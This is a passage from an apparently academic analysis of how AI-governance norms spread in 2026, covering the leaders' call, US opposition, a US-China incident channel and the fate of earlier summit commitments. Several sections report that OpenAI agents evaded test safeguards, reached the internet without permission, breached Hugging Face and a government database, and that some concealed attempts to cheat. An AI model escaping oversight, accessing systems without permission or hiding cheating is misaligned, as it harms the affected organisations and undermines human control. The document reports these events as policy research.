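When the leaders gave their reasons in September, they first described AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission, and then mentioned the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". Gottheimer also cited both. The order of events suggests that the incidents were the trigger. The Global Call had been public for a year without producing a statement by heads of government, and the leaders published theirs two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Even Sam Altman, who has usually favoured moving fast, said after the escape that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

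In John Kingdon's terms, the escape opened a policy window, and people who had spent a year talking to diplomats had proposals ready. An incident alone does not determine whether a government asks for testing, a new institution or a ban. If the letters mattered, it was probably by making some responses look normal by the time leaders needed one. But the Global Call had promoted prohibition for a year, and the leaders did not choose it.

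## Norm cascades: does support for AI rules spread from state to state?

The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 left their text open for others to sign. The number of signatories grew from 20 countries to about 30 by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a Slovak report on what appears to be the same call. The newcomers may have joined because the others had, as in a norm cascade, or because the same events had alarmed all the signatories, in which case they would probably have signed anyway. A few early supporters can eventually bring in nearly everyone if governments follow one another, but if each is only reacting to the news, support will stop growing when the news stops.

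### Why states follow one another

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that states accept a norm for different reasons at different stages. Before the tipping point, campaigners act from empathy, altruism or belief, and governments give way mainly to pressure from their own citizens. Women's suffrage is their best evidence. The campaign began in 1848 at a convention in Seneca Falls, New York, and by 1930, women could vote in 20 countries, all of which had faced strong pressure from suffrage groups at home. In the next 20 years another 48 countries followed, including some where governments faced no such pressure.

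The late adopters were thinking about other governments. Some wanted legitimacy, because citizens judge their rulers partly by what foreigners say about them. Some wanted to conform, to show that their country belonged among modern or liberal states. Leaders also wanted esteem, both from others and from themselves. Governments that feel unsure of their standing should therefore be the most eager to sign up. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's finding that Japan, insecure about its place as a political leader, was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees.

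Finnemore and Sikkink think "contagion" is too passive a word for how norms spread between states. They describe a process of "socialisation", in which early adopters, international organisations and campaigners press the remaining states to adopt the norm, using praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. In the last stage, lawyers, officers and civil servants learn the norm in their training and follow it out of habit. Few people now debate whether armies should spare medics, for example, but no rule on AI is close to that level of acceptance.

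### Counting states

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest two conditions for a tipping point. First, norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them, which today means 65 of the UN's 193 members. Second, the adopters must include enough critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

| Count | States | Share | What a state had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
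| OECD principles on AI, May 2019 | 42 | 22% of UN members | Endorse non-binding principles |
| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | 20 | 10% of UN members | Sign a text that asks for testing and for governments to explore an institution |
| Apparently the same call, 2 November 2026 | About 30 | About 16% of UN members | The same |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | 98 | 51% of UN members | Support binding rules or be open to them |
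| General Assembly speeches, September 2026 | 128 | 66% of the 194 delegations that spoke | Mention AI |

The leaders' call was 45 short of a third of all states at its launch and about 35 short in November. Some reports slightly overstate its size. *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response (Aguirre, 2026), refers to 22 countries, but 22 is the number of signatories, not countries, on the list that Finland's president published.

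The growth of the leaders' call is more impressive. About ten more countries joined in six weeks, or roughly seven a month. During its cascade, support for the land mine ban grew from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December, or about nine a month. At seven a month, the leaders' call would reach 65 states around April 2027. But the call is much easier to sign, because it places no new duty on governments, whereas the mine ban required them to give up a weapon.

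The 98 states on autonomous weapons exceed the one-third threshold by 33, but no treaty has followed. This is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink, who claim that tipping is rare below a third of states, not that it always happens above it. But it shows that a count of states is a poor way to predict a treaty when a single objector can block one. No one knows how many of the states that are merely open to binding rules would sign a treaty.

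The one-third figure has weaknesses too. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. They also suggest a different threshold for treaties, the number of ratifications needed for a treaty to take effect. For the Mine Ban Treaty that number was 40, about a fifth of all states at the time. A threshold that scholars can identify only after a norm has tipped is hard to test, so for AI it is safer to treat 65 states as a rough marker than as an exact cutoff.

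### Which states are critical for AI?

Which states are critical depends on the norm. For a norm against governments using AI to score their citizens, every government is critical within its own borders, because no other state can comply on its behalf. For a norm on autonomous weapons, the critical states are the ones that make and export them.

The United States and China matter far more than other states for control of the most advanced AI. According to the UN scientific panel, they together have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so a norm that neither accepts leaves out most of what it is supposed to govern. Neither signed the leaders' call, which makes it resemble a land mine ban without France, Britain or any other large producer.

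Supporters of the call can respond that some signatories have leverage over AI companies. The Netherlands signed, and it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which these companies depend on. The European Commission also signed, and it can restrict which models reach a market of about 450 million people. But the Dutch government would face serious consequences if it used ASML to pressure Washington, and signing a statement does not show that it would do so.

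Finnemore and Sikkink add that a state can be critical because of its moral stature. When South Africa under Nelson Mandela backed the mine ban, it influenced other African states in particular. South Africa's president also signed the leaders' call, but moral stature probably matters less when two states own most of the technology.

A norm can cascade without the support of every critical state, as the mine ban did without the United States. The norm life cycle has no obvious place for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed November's Paris declaration on AI safety, but their government did not. If the leading developers all kept to a norm, it could achieve much of its purpose even in a country whose government had rejected it. Some of the critical actors for AI would then be companies.

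### The ethics principles of 2016 to 2021

AI has already produced one apparent norm cascade. From about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, researchers in Zurich, analysed 84 of these documents, nearly nine in ten of them published after 2016. They found convergence on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed widely on what each principle required.

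In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries endorsed the OECD's principles on AI. A month later the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted principles copied almost word for word from the OECD's text and acknowledged the source. This added six countries that had not endorsed the OECD version, including China, India and Russia, for a total of 48. In November 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI.

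The first step looks like imitation, because the G20 named its source. The last step doesn't look much like a cascade, in which states adopt a norm one after another, because the total went from 48 to nearly every country in one decision and never stood at 65. UNESCO's members also took on no binding duty and had little reason to hold out. The United States was absent because it had left the organisation, which it rejoined in 2023.

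Shared events may also explain why the 84 documents are similar. AI had improved very fast after 2012, and scandals over personal data and biased software had exposed the same problems in many countries. Authors who had never read one another could easily have chosen transparency and privacy as principles.

Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, tried to separate such explanations by comparing official EU and American documents from 2018 to 2023. American policy moved substantially towards the EU's idea of "trustworthy AI", though the United States did not follow the EU in adopting binding law. Harrison attributes the shift mainly to emulation (American officials copied an approach they thought good) and competition (they did not want to lose ground to Europe).

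The study is useful because it follows documents in order and does not infer influence from resemblance. But it was designed to measure the EU's influence, so the EU was the expected source from the beginning. The United States and most EU governments had also endorsed the OECD principles in 2019, so convergence on a text both sides had accepted is weaker evidence that one side led the other.

### Human control of AI in 2026

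The second candidate for a cascade is the norm that people must keep control of the most advanced AI. In September 2026 the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of the 194 delegations in the annual debate had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (尚, 2026) adds that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. AI was still not the main theme, and Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that "peace" stood out above every other word.

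The rise is large, but it measures attention to AI, not support for a norm. Donald Trump praised "super intelligence" and rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and his speech is presumably one of the 128. The comparison also starts in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it exaggerates the effect of recent events. Much of the increase may have come in 2023, and the two figures cannot show how much came after the summer of 2026. The speeches are public, so a researcher could count the mentions for each year in between and record which speakers asked for rules.

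On 23 September the subject reached the Security Council, which had discussed AI in general since 2023. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting and sent its foreign minister to chair it. He justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

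The speakers from outside government were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that they spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Bengio went furthest. He said that the companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and he asked for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

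The governments' replies, most of which come from 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, divide over who should decide:

- France wanted AI to advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control it, with rules that states draw up together within the UN.
- Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent.
- China asked for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security.
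- Russia agreed that human control comes first, but said that each state should decide on controls for itself.
- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Even Russia accepted human control in principle. States disagree about whether they owe one another an account of how they maintain it. Accepting one set of AI norms also does not commit a government to accepting the next. Kratsios had welcomed the OECD principles in Paris in 2019, when he worked for Trump's first administration, but they were voluntary and came mostly from allies.

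When Washington explained its position on mines in Korea in the past, it was asking for an exception to a rule, and Finnemore and Sikkink took those explanations as a sign of a norm. Kratsios, by contrast, argued in his speech that the rule itself would be wrong. A state that argues this way has not yet felt much pressure to conform.

The meeting was a briefing, and the Council set no standards. Two months later Guterres returned to the Council and asked states to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and on shared ways to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

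### Imitation or a common shock?

The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when it starts to rain, people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time without copying one another. Governments can likewise adopt similar rules independently because they are reacting to the same event, which political scientists call a common shock. In a simple count of adopters, this looks the same as a cascade.

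The shock of 2026 came when OpenAI's agents got past a test's safeguards, reached the internet without permission and breached Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July. The UN panel found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that some had concealed their attempts to cheat. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

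Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the attention at the Assembly to a common shock, namely such incidents and warnings from company insiders. Three kinds of evidence could distinguish a common shock from imitation.

If governments were reacting to the incident, the most exposed should have signed first. If they were imitating each other, adoption should have spread through allies and neighbours. The incident began in an American company, but the United States did not sign, while four of the five Nordic countries were among the first 20 signatories. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) names Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, as joint initiators of the call. This favours the view that support spread through personal ties. But *The Group Chat Where World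 Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that when Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, he replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." A text message rarely changes anyone's mind that quickly, so Carney evidently agreed already and Støre gave him something to sign.

Copied wording is a sign of imitation, because governments that react separately should describe the problem in different words. The leaders' call doesn't help here because everyone signed the same text. The Paris declaration is better evidence, since its signatories named the call and the Council meeting among the efforts they were building on. Such comparisons need care because versions of the same text can differ. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the version from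 the Prime Minister of Canada does not. A researcher with only the Canadian text might wrongly conclude that governments had dropped verification.

A shock should produce a burst of activity that fades, while a cascade should speed up as more states join. By 14 September, a week before the leaders published their call, France was already planning the Council meeting, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). So France wasn't copying the call, and both efforts came within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. But they were not fully independent, because Carney and Emmanuel Macron were discussing AI regulation in person at about the time of Støre's text. Twenty countries joined the call on the first day, and about ten more joined in the next six weeks. That is neither a collapse nor an acceleration, and a single count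 in early November is not enough to show a trend.

The shock probably explains why so many leaders wanted to act in September, and personal recruitment explains why these 20 took the same action. Finnemore and Sikkink would place that in the first stage, when a few states become leaders of a norm, and not in the cascade. Under their theory, governments should adopt a norm after a tipping point even when nobody at home is asking for it. Researchers could test this by checking whether each new signatory had faced a domestic campaign, hostile questions in parliament or an incident of its own. If later signatories were increasingly unlikely to have faced any of these, imitation would be the better explanation.

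### Objections to the life cycle

Some critics say that the model is too linear because it has norms emerge, spread and settle, whereas real norms stall, go backwards or change their meaning. Finnemore and Sikkink didn't claim that success was inevitable; they wrote that many norms never tip and that nothing guarantees the last stage. But the political scientists Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True argued in 2012 that norms spread partly because they are vague, so people keep arguing about their content after adopting them. "Meaningful human control" is a good example, since diplomats replaced it with weaker phrases as more states had to agree. Counting adopters doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that they have all adopted the same thing.

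Another complaint is that scholars built the model from successes. Anyone who studies only suffrage, land mines and the Red Cross will find entrepreneurs and tipping points, but may not notice how often similar efforts fail. Finnemore and Sikkink mention one failure, the campaign against alcohol, which was powerful and drew many of the same people as the campaign for women's votes but never reached a tipping point. They explain the difference by the content of the norms, since equality and protection from bodily harm appeal across cultures. One failure is a small sample, but AI provides more failures to study, because campaigners have published dated proposals that failed, such as the six-month pause of 2023. Researchers can compare these with proposals that governments took up.

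Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, objected in 2004 that theories of this kind treat Southern states as receivers of Western ideas. He studied how South-East Asian governments handled two foreign proposals. They accepted regional security talks after reshaping them to fit their own habits of consensus and non-interference. They resisted intervention in one another's affairs, which they could not reshape in that way. He used the term localisation for the process in which local leaders choose a foreign idea, remove the parts that do not fit and attach the rest to norms they already hold.

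The leaders' call shows a similar pattern. In it, the leaders ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for evaluation expertise in every region. Developing countries have long made these demands, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the call. The text does not show who asked for the clauses, but a model in which the South learns norms from the North would not predict them.

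Defenders of the life cycle can reply that it concerns when states adopt a norm, while localisation concerns how they change it. Finnemore and Sikkink's history also includes a case in which the South led, since the first intergovernmental agency for women was an inter-American commission created in 1928. Yet the two scholars expect Western norms to spread more easily than others, and a researcher who starts from that expectation may not look for influence in the other direction.

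The last objection is that policies can spread without any norm entrepreneur. *The Missing Norm Champions* (2026), a paper for a conference of British international relations scholars, notes that more than 60 countries have published national AI policies since 2016, over two dozen of them in the developing world. It argues that this happened without any push from international organisations.

That is a fair warning against assuming that a campaigner is behind every wave of similar policies. But a wave that lacks one kind of champion may still have others. Canada published a national AI strategy in 2017 that other governments could copy, and consultants and technology companies have an interest in promoting such strategies. UNESCO has also helped dozens of countries assess their readiness for AI since 2021, which is at least mild encouragement to adopt one.

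A national AI strategy may not express a norm at all. Most are plans for growth, and a government without one loses investment more than respect. Where respect does matter, these strategies support part of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. They cite Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman, who argued that developing countries may buy advanced weapons because modern states are supposed to have them, whether or not they need them in a war. A government that publishes an AI strategy for the same reason is seeking esteem, and it can do that even if no one campaigned for the policy.

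## Resistance to new norms, and whether influence lasts

The United States opposes a popular norm in public, although a government that publishes an AI strategy to win respect has little reason to do so. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international controls on AI, while other leaders asked for them. In 2016 the political scientist Alan Bloomfield proposed the term "norm antipreneurs" for actors in this role, who defend the existing normative order against a proposed norm.

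Bloomfield thought that researchers had studied people who promote norms far more than people who resist them. He placed both on one spectrum, with "creative resisters" in between, who accept that some change is coming and try to limit or reshape it. Calling someone a resister implies no moral judgement. For example, lawyers who defended the ban on torture after September 2001, when American officials wanted exceptions, were resisters too, because they were protecting an existing norm.

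### Why resisting is easier

Antipreneurs' most important advantage is the veto point, a stage in a procedure where one actor or a small group can stop a proposal. Campaigners have to get past every veto point, so their opponents need to win at only one. The weapons convention's consensus rule gives every member a veto, and an American president who signs a treaty still needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

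Delay also helps opponents of a new norm. A campaign has to keep raising money and holding press attention, while a government spends almost nothing by refusing. Delay is especially useful with AI because companies release several generations of models during a two-year mandate. Meanwhile, armies and businesses get used to the practices campaigners wanted to prevent.

Antipreneurs can also argue that existing law is enough, as Russia does on autonomous weapons. This is often partly true, since laws against hacking, fraud and unsafe products still apply when someone uses AI to break them. The argument also puts the burden of proof on reformers, who have to show a gap in the law, and that is difficult before anything has gone wrong. An accident can shift that burden. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people who thought the existing rules were enough had to explain why those rules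 had not prevented it.

### The American position in September 2026

On 22 September, the day after the leaders' call for control of frontier AI, Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he also promised to watch the technology closely. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift towards global governance. Kratsios later posted that the United States was still "committed to diplomacy and dialogue" on the subject (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

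American officials have given several reasons for this position.

- Growth: Trump said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".
- Doubt about the warnings: he told the Assembly that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all".
- Existing powers: he wrote on social media that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.
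- Sovereignty: Kratsios's objection is to international control, which would give other governments a say over American companies.
- Security: the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

The first three come from Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

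The arguments from sovereignty and security are the strongest. Nobody has yet shown how inspectors would check that a secret laboratory in a rival country was obeying a limit, and a state that obeyed alone could lose its lead. American voters also can't remove the officials of an international body. The comparison with climate change is weaker, because the planet has warmed roughly as climate scientists predicted. It also leaves out the fact that the heads of American AI companies are among those now warning about AI.

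The argument from existing powers may reassure Americans, but it offers little reassurance to other countries. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, but Australians have no vote on how Washington uses its powers. Washington also has not used them mainly to enforce safety standards. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that Trump singled out its chief executive by name when he wrote about his powers over the industry.

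Trump's government took this position before the incidents of 2026. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account by the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, describes the adviser giving the Security Council much the same message in September 2025. OpenAI's disclosure of the escape therefore did not cause the American refusal, nor did it end it. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with the views of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

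The United States is only partly an antipreneur in Bloomfield's sense. It defends an old principle, that each state governs the technology on its own territory. But American governments had signed several international statements on AI safety by 2024, so Trump's officials are also undoing part of the existing order, and they have their own programme, which favours rapid adoption and few rules. According to Stan, Washington asked the G20 not to govern AI. As the group's host in 2026, the United States has had more influence over the agenda than a single vote would give it.

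### The US-China arrangement on AI incidents

On 26 September, four days after Trump's speech, the American and Chinese governments announced an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The announcement followed Xi's visit to Washington and included other business. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, lists further work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal, continued talks on rare earths, and a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces.

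The agreement came out of trade talks. Shortly before the summit, Bessent discussed trade and AI with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Stan reports that the Americans used those talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) confirm in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

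Campaigners and experts had wanted something similar. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 23 September Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast systems to report and classify them. Both spoke after the American proposal, so their speeches cannot have been its source. Experts had published papers recommending AI crisis lines in earlier years, and one of these may have given an official the idea. But Trump and Xi agreed on an arrangement between their two countries, while Bengio wanted arrangements that many states would share.

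The U.S.-China AI alert channel may not be ready for a crisis. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Washington calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", while Beijing calls them a dialogue on AI.

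Before the next summit, Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention a military pledge. Human involvement is also a much weaker standard than Article 36's "meaningful human control".

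A norm and a bargain differ in who can complain when somebody breaks them. If Washington failed to report an incident, Beijing could protest, but Australia or Kenya would have no standing to do so, because nobody had promised them anything. Either side could also give up the channel in exchange for something else. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

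Bargains between rivals sometimes become wider norms. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing one another, and other navies later signed similar agreements with Moscow. The Center on International Cooperation sees a "narrow US–China deal" as one of three parallel efforts, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes, and thinks the three might eventually come together at the UN.

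### Can opposition help a norm?

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that a norm can spread faster because great powers oppose it. Her cases are the land mine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed. The 2008 convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode on landing and kill civilians later. Norway invited willing states to Oslo in February 2007, after members of the weapons convention had failed to agree to start negotiations. Fifteen months later, 107 states adopted the cluster munitions treaty in Dublin.

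Scholars had usually assumed that a norm emerges either with the backing of great powers or in spite of their opposition. Petrova describes another route, which depends on governments that want to lead. When the great powers refuse a norm, a small or middle-sized state can win attention by leading in their place. Campaigners then publicly praise such states by name, and others join to share the credit. Petrova contrasts this with the usual account, in which states copy their peers and campaigners shame those that lag behind. In her account, the cascade of states adopting the norm also starts earlier than the standard theory predicts.

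Some of this fits AI. Finland and Norway started the leaders' call, France and Britain have tried to convene others, and none of the four is an AI superpower. The first 20 countries had signed by the day before Trump's speech, so it cannot have prompted them. It could have encouraged the ten or so that followed, although his government's view had been public for a year. Researchers could check whether the later signatories mentioned Washington in explaining their decision.

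The land mine campaign also depended on each state that joined the ban giving up its own mines, which removed some danger whatever the United States did. By contrast, most signatories of the leaders' call have no frontier AI developer to restrain, so more signatures from similar countries would not directly change what American and Chinese laboratories do.

Supporters of the call can answer that a stigma also affects states that refuse to sign. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but it banned exports of mines in 1992 and hardly used them over the next three decades. Yet it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. In both of Petrova's cases, opposition helped produce a treaty quickly, but the great powers went back to the weapons when they wanted them badly enough.

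Markets give outsiders some leverage over AI that they lacked over landmines. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) discusses the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way European rules spread abroad. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law, and it may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. This works best for products on sale, but a developer can run a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

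The AI companies also disagree with their own government, a situation with no close parallel in the mine campaign. Altman asked the Security Council for common standards, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A norm cascade among other countries might therefore win over the developers even if Washington did not sign. But Trump has reminded the companies of his powers over them, and a company that depends on government contracts and permits has reason to be careful.

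Petrova's argument therefore applies best to norms on autonomous weapons and government surveillance, where each state can comply by changing what its own army or police do. For limits on the most advanced models, she gives good reason to expect many signatures, but not much change in the laboratories.

### Five tests of lasting influence

A proposal can reach an official text and then disappear. Influence lasts if a proposal still affects what officials or companies do after the people and events that put it on the agenda are gone. No single measure captures this, but researchers can check five things.

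1. Wording: do later texts reuse the proposal's language, especially if their drafters had no connection with the campaign?
2. Money and staff: does anyone have a budget and a job that depend on the norm?
3. Domestic law: can a court or regulator enforce it?
4. Change of government: does it survive when its opponents win an election?
5. Conduct: do states or companies do something that they would otherwise not have done?

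Wording is the easiest test to apply, but it gives the weakest evidence because drafters copy familiar phrases without intending to act on them. Conduct is the most important test and the hardest to apply, since it requires estimating what would have happened without the norm. The table applies the five tests to four cases.

| Test | OECD principles, 2019 | Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Seoul company commitments, 2024 | AI summits, 2023–2026 |
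|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Reused widely | Little trace | Reused in law and in the Paris declaration of 2026 | Warnings about catastrophe faded |
| Money and staff | A permanent team at the OECD | Expert centres, now under the OECD | Only the companies' own | No secretariat, a new host each time |
| Domestic law | The definition of AI | None | California, New York, EU | None directly |
| Change of government | Survived in the United States | Survived through a merger | Now partly depends on state laws | The United States signed, refused, then signed again |
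| Conduct | Hard to show | No clear evidence | Some change, uneven | Some, through the testing institutes |

### The OECD principles and the Global Partnership

The OECD principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and the G20 copied, have influenced law mainly through their definition of AI. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law on AI research that defined AI almost exactly as the OECD had, as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". When Trump revoked his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, his order used that law's definition of AI. The OECD's phrase has thus remained in use through two changes of government, including under a president who rejects international control of AI.

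This influence is real but limited, because a definition decides what a law covers and does not oblige anyone to be fair or transparent. The OECD also has permanent staff who revise the principles and track national AI policies on a public website. Their reports show that governments have adopted many strategies and guidelines, but not how many of these resulted from the principles.

In 2025 the OECD published the first reports by companies and other organisations on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The reports are useful for comparison, but the 20 participating organisations wrote their own, and nobody audits them.

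The Global Partnership on AI shows that an institution can outlast its purpose. Its members kept it going by asking very little of one another. Membership grew to 29, and the merger with the OECD's work brought the total to 44. Its expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo kept some of their projects. But it never produced the assessment of the whole field that France and Canada had originally planned, and it has had little visible effect on domestic law or company conduct.

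### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set the level at which a risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

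Companies kept the promise to publish fairly well. The evaluator METR counted 12 companies with such frameworks by December 2025, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Some would have written one without the summit, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. The commitments more plausibly explain the frameworks of companies such as Naver and G42, which had not published one by then.

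The frameworks' content was much weaker. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or said at what point it would pause development. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 52%. How meaningful the scores are depends partly on how well aviation or nuclear standards suit AI, but the missing thresholds are a clear failure because the companies had promised them.

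In a separate study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they disclosed about the promises they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. These scores measure openness more directly than security, because a company may protect its weights well and say little about it.

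Politicians have tried to hold companies to the Seoul text. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Accountability politics is usually weak when, as in this case, no one has the authority to decide whether a promise was kept.

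The promise to stop has weakened too. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training whenever its safety measures fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would not help if its competitors carried on. That argument is hard to dismiss, but the Seoul text contains no exception for what rivals do. Both companies announced delays in the autumn of 2026, but these followed incidents, so they are weak evidence of whether the 2024 promise had any force.

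The commitments have lasted best in law. In September 2025 California required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and its legislators noted that companies had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. New York passed a similar law that December, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a framework. Companies can't rewrite a statute as they can a voluntary pledge, but the American laws are not entirely safe, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

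### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Csernatoni complained in October 2024 that the summits were turning into "pageantry", and correctly predicted that the next one, in Paris, would play down safety in favour of economic growth. In 2023 at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had warned that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. The Paris statement of February 2025 was mainly about inclusion, sustainability and access to AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not.

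The American and British governments refused to sign the statement for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. British officials said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Antipreneurs and disappointed supporters can thus both refuse to sign, and they can't be told apart from a list of signatories alone.

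The institutions that came out of the early summits lasted better than the declarations. Britain still has the institute it set up in 2023 to test advanced models, although it replaced "safety" with "security" in the name days after the Paris summit. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it open. The new names reflect a change of priorities, as both governments now emphasise national security and say less about social harms. But staff who can test frontier models are scarce, and a government that has hired them can give them other work.

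The next summit was held in New Delhi in February 2026, with "impact" in its title. Eighty-six countries signed the declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated there that his government rejected global governance of AI. This did not contradict his country's signature, because the declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary initiatives but created no duties. Companies also made new promises to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages, which may well be useful but do not concern dangerous capabilities. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories tripled, and the warning of catastrophe that had prompted the first summit was dropped from the main text.

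## Who is heard in elite networks, and who is not

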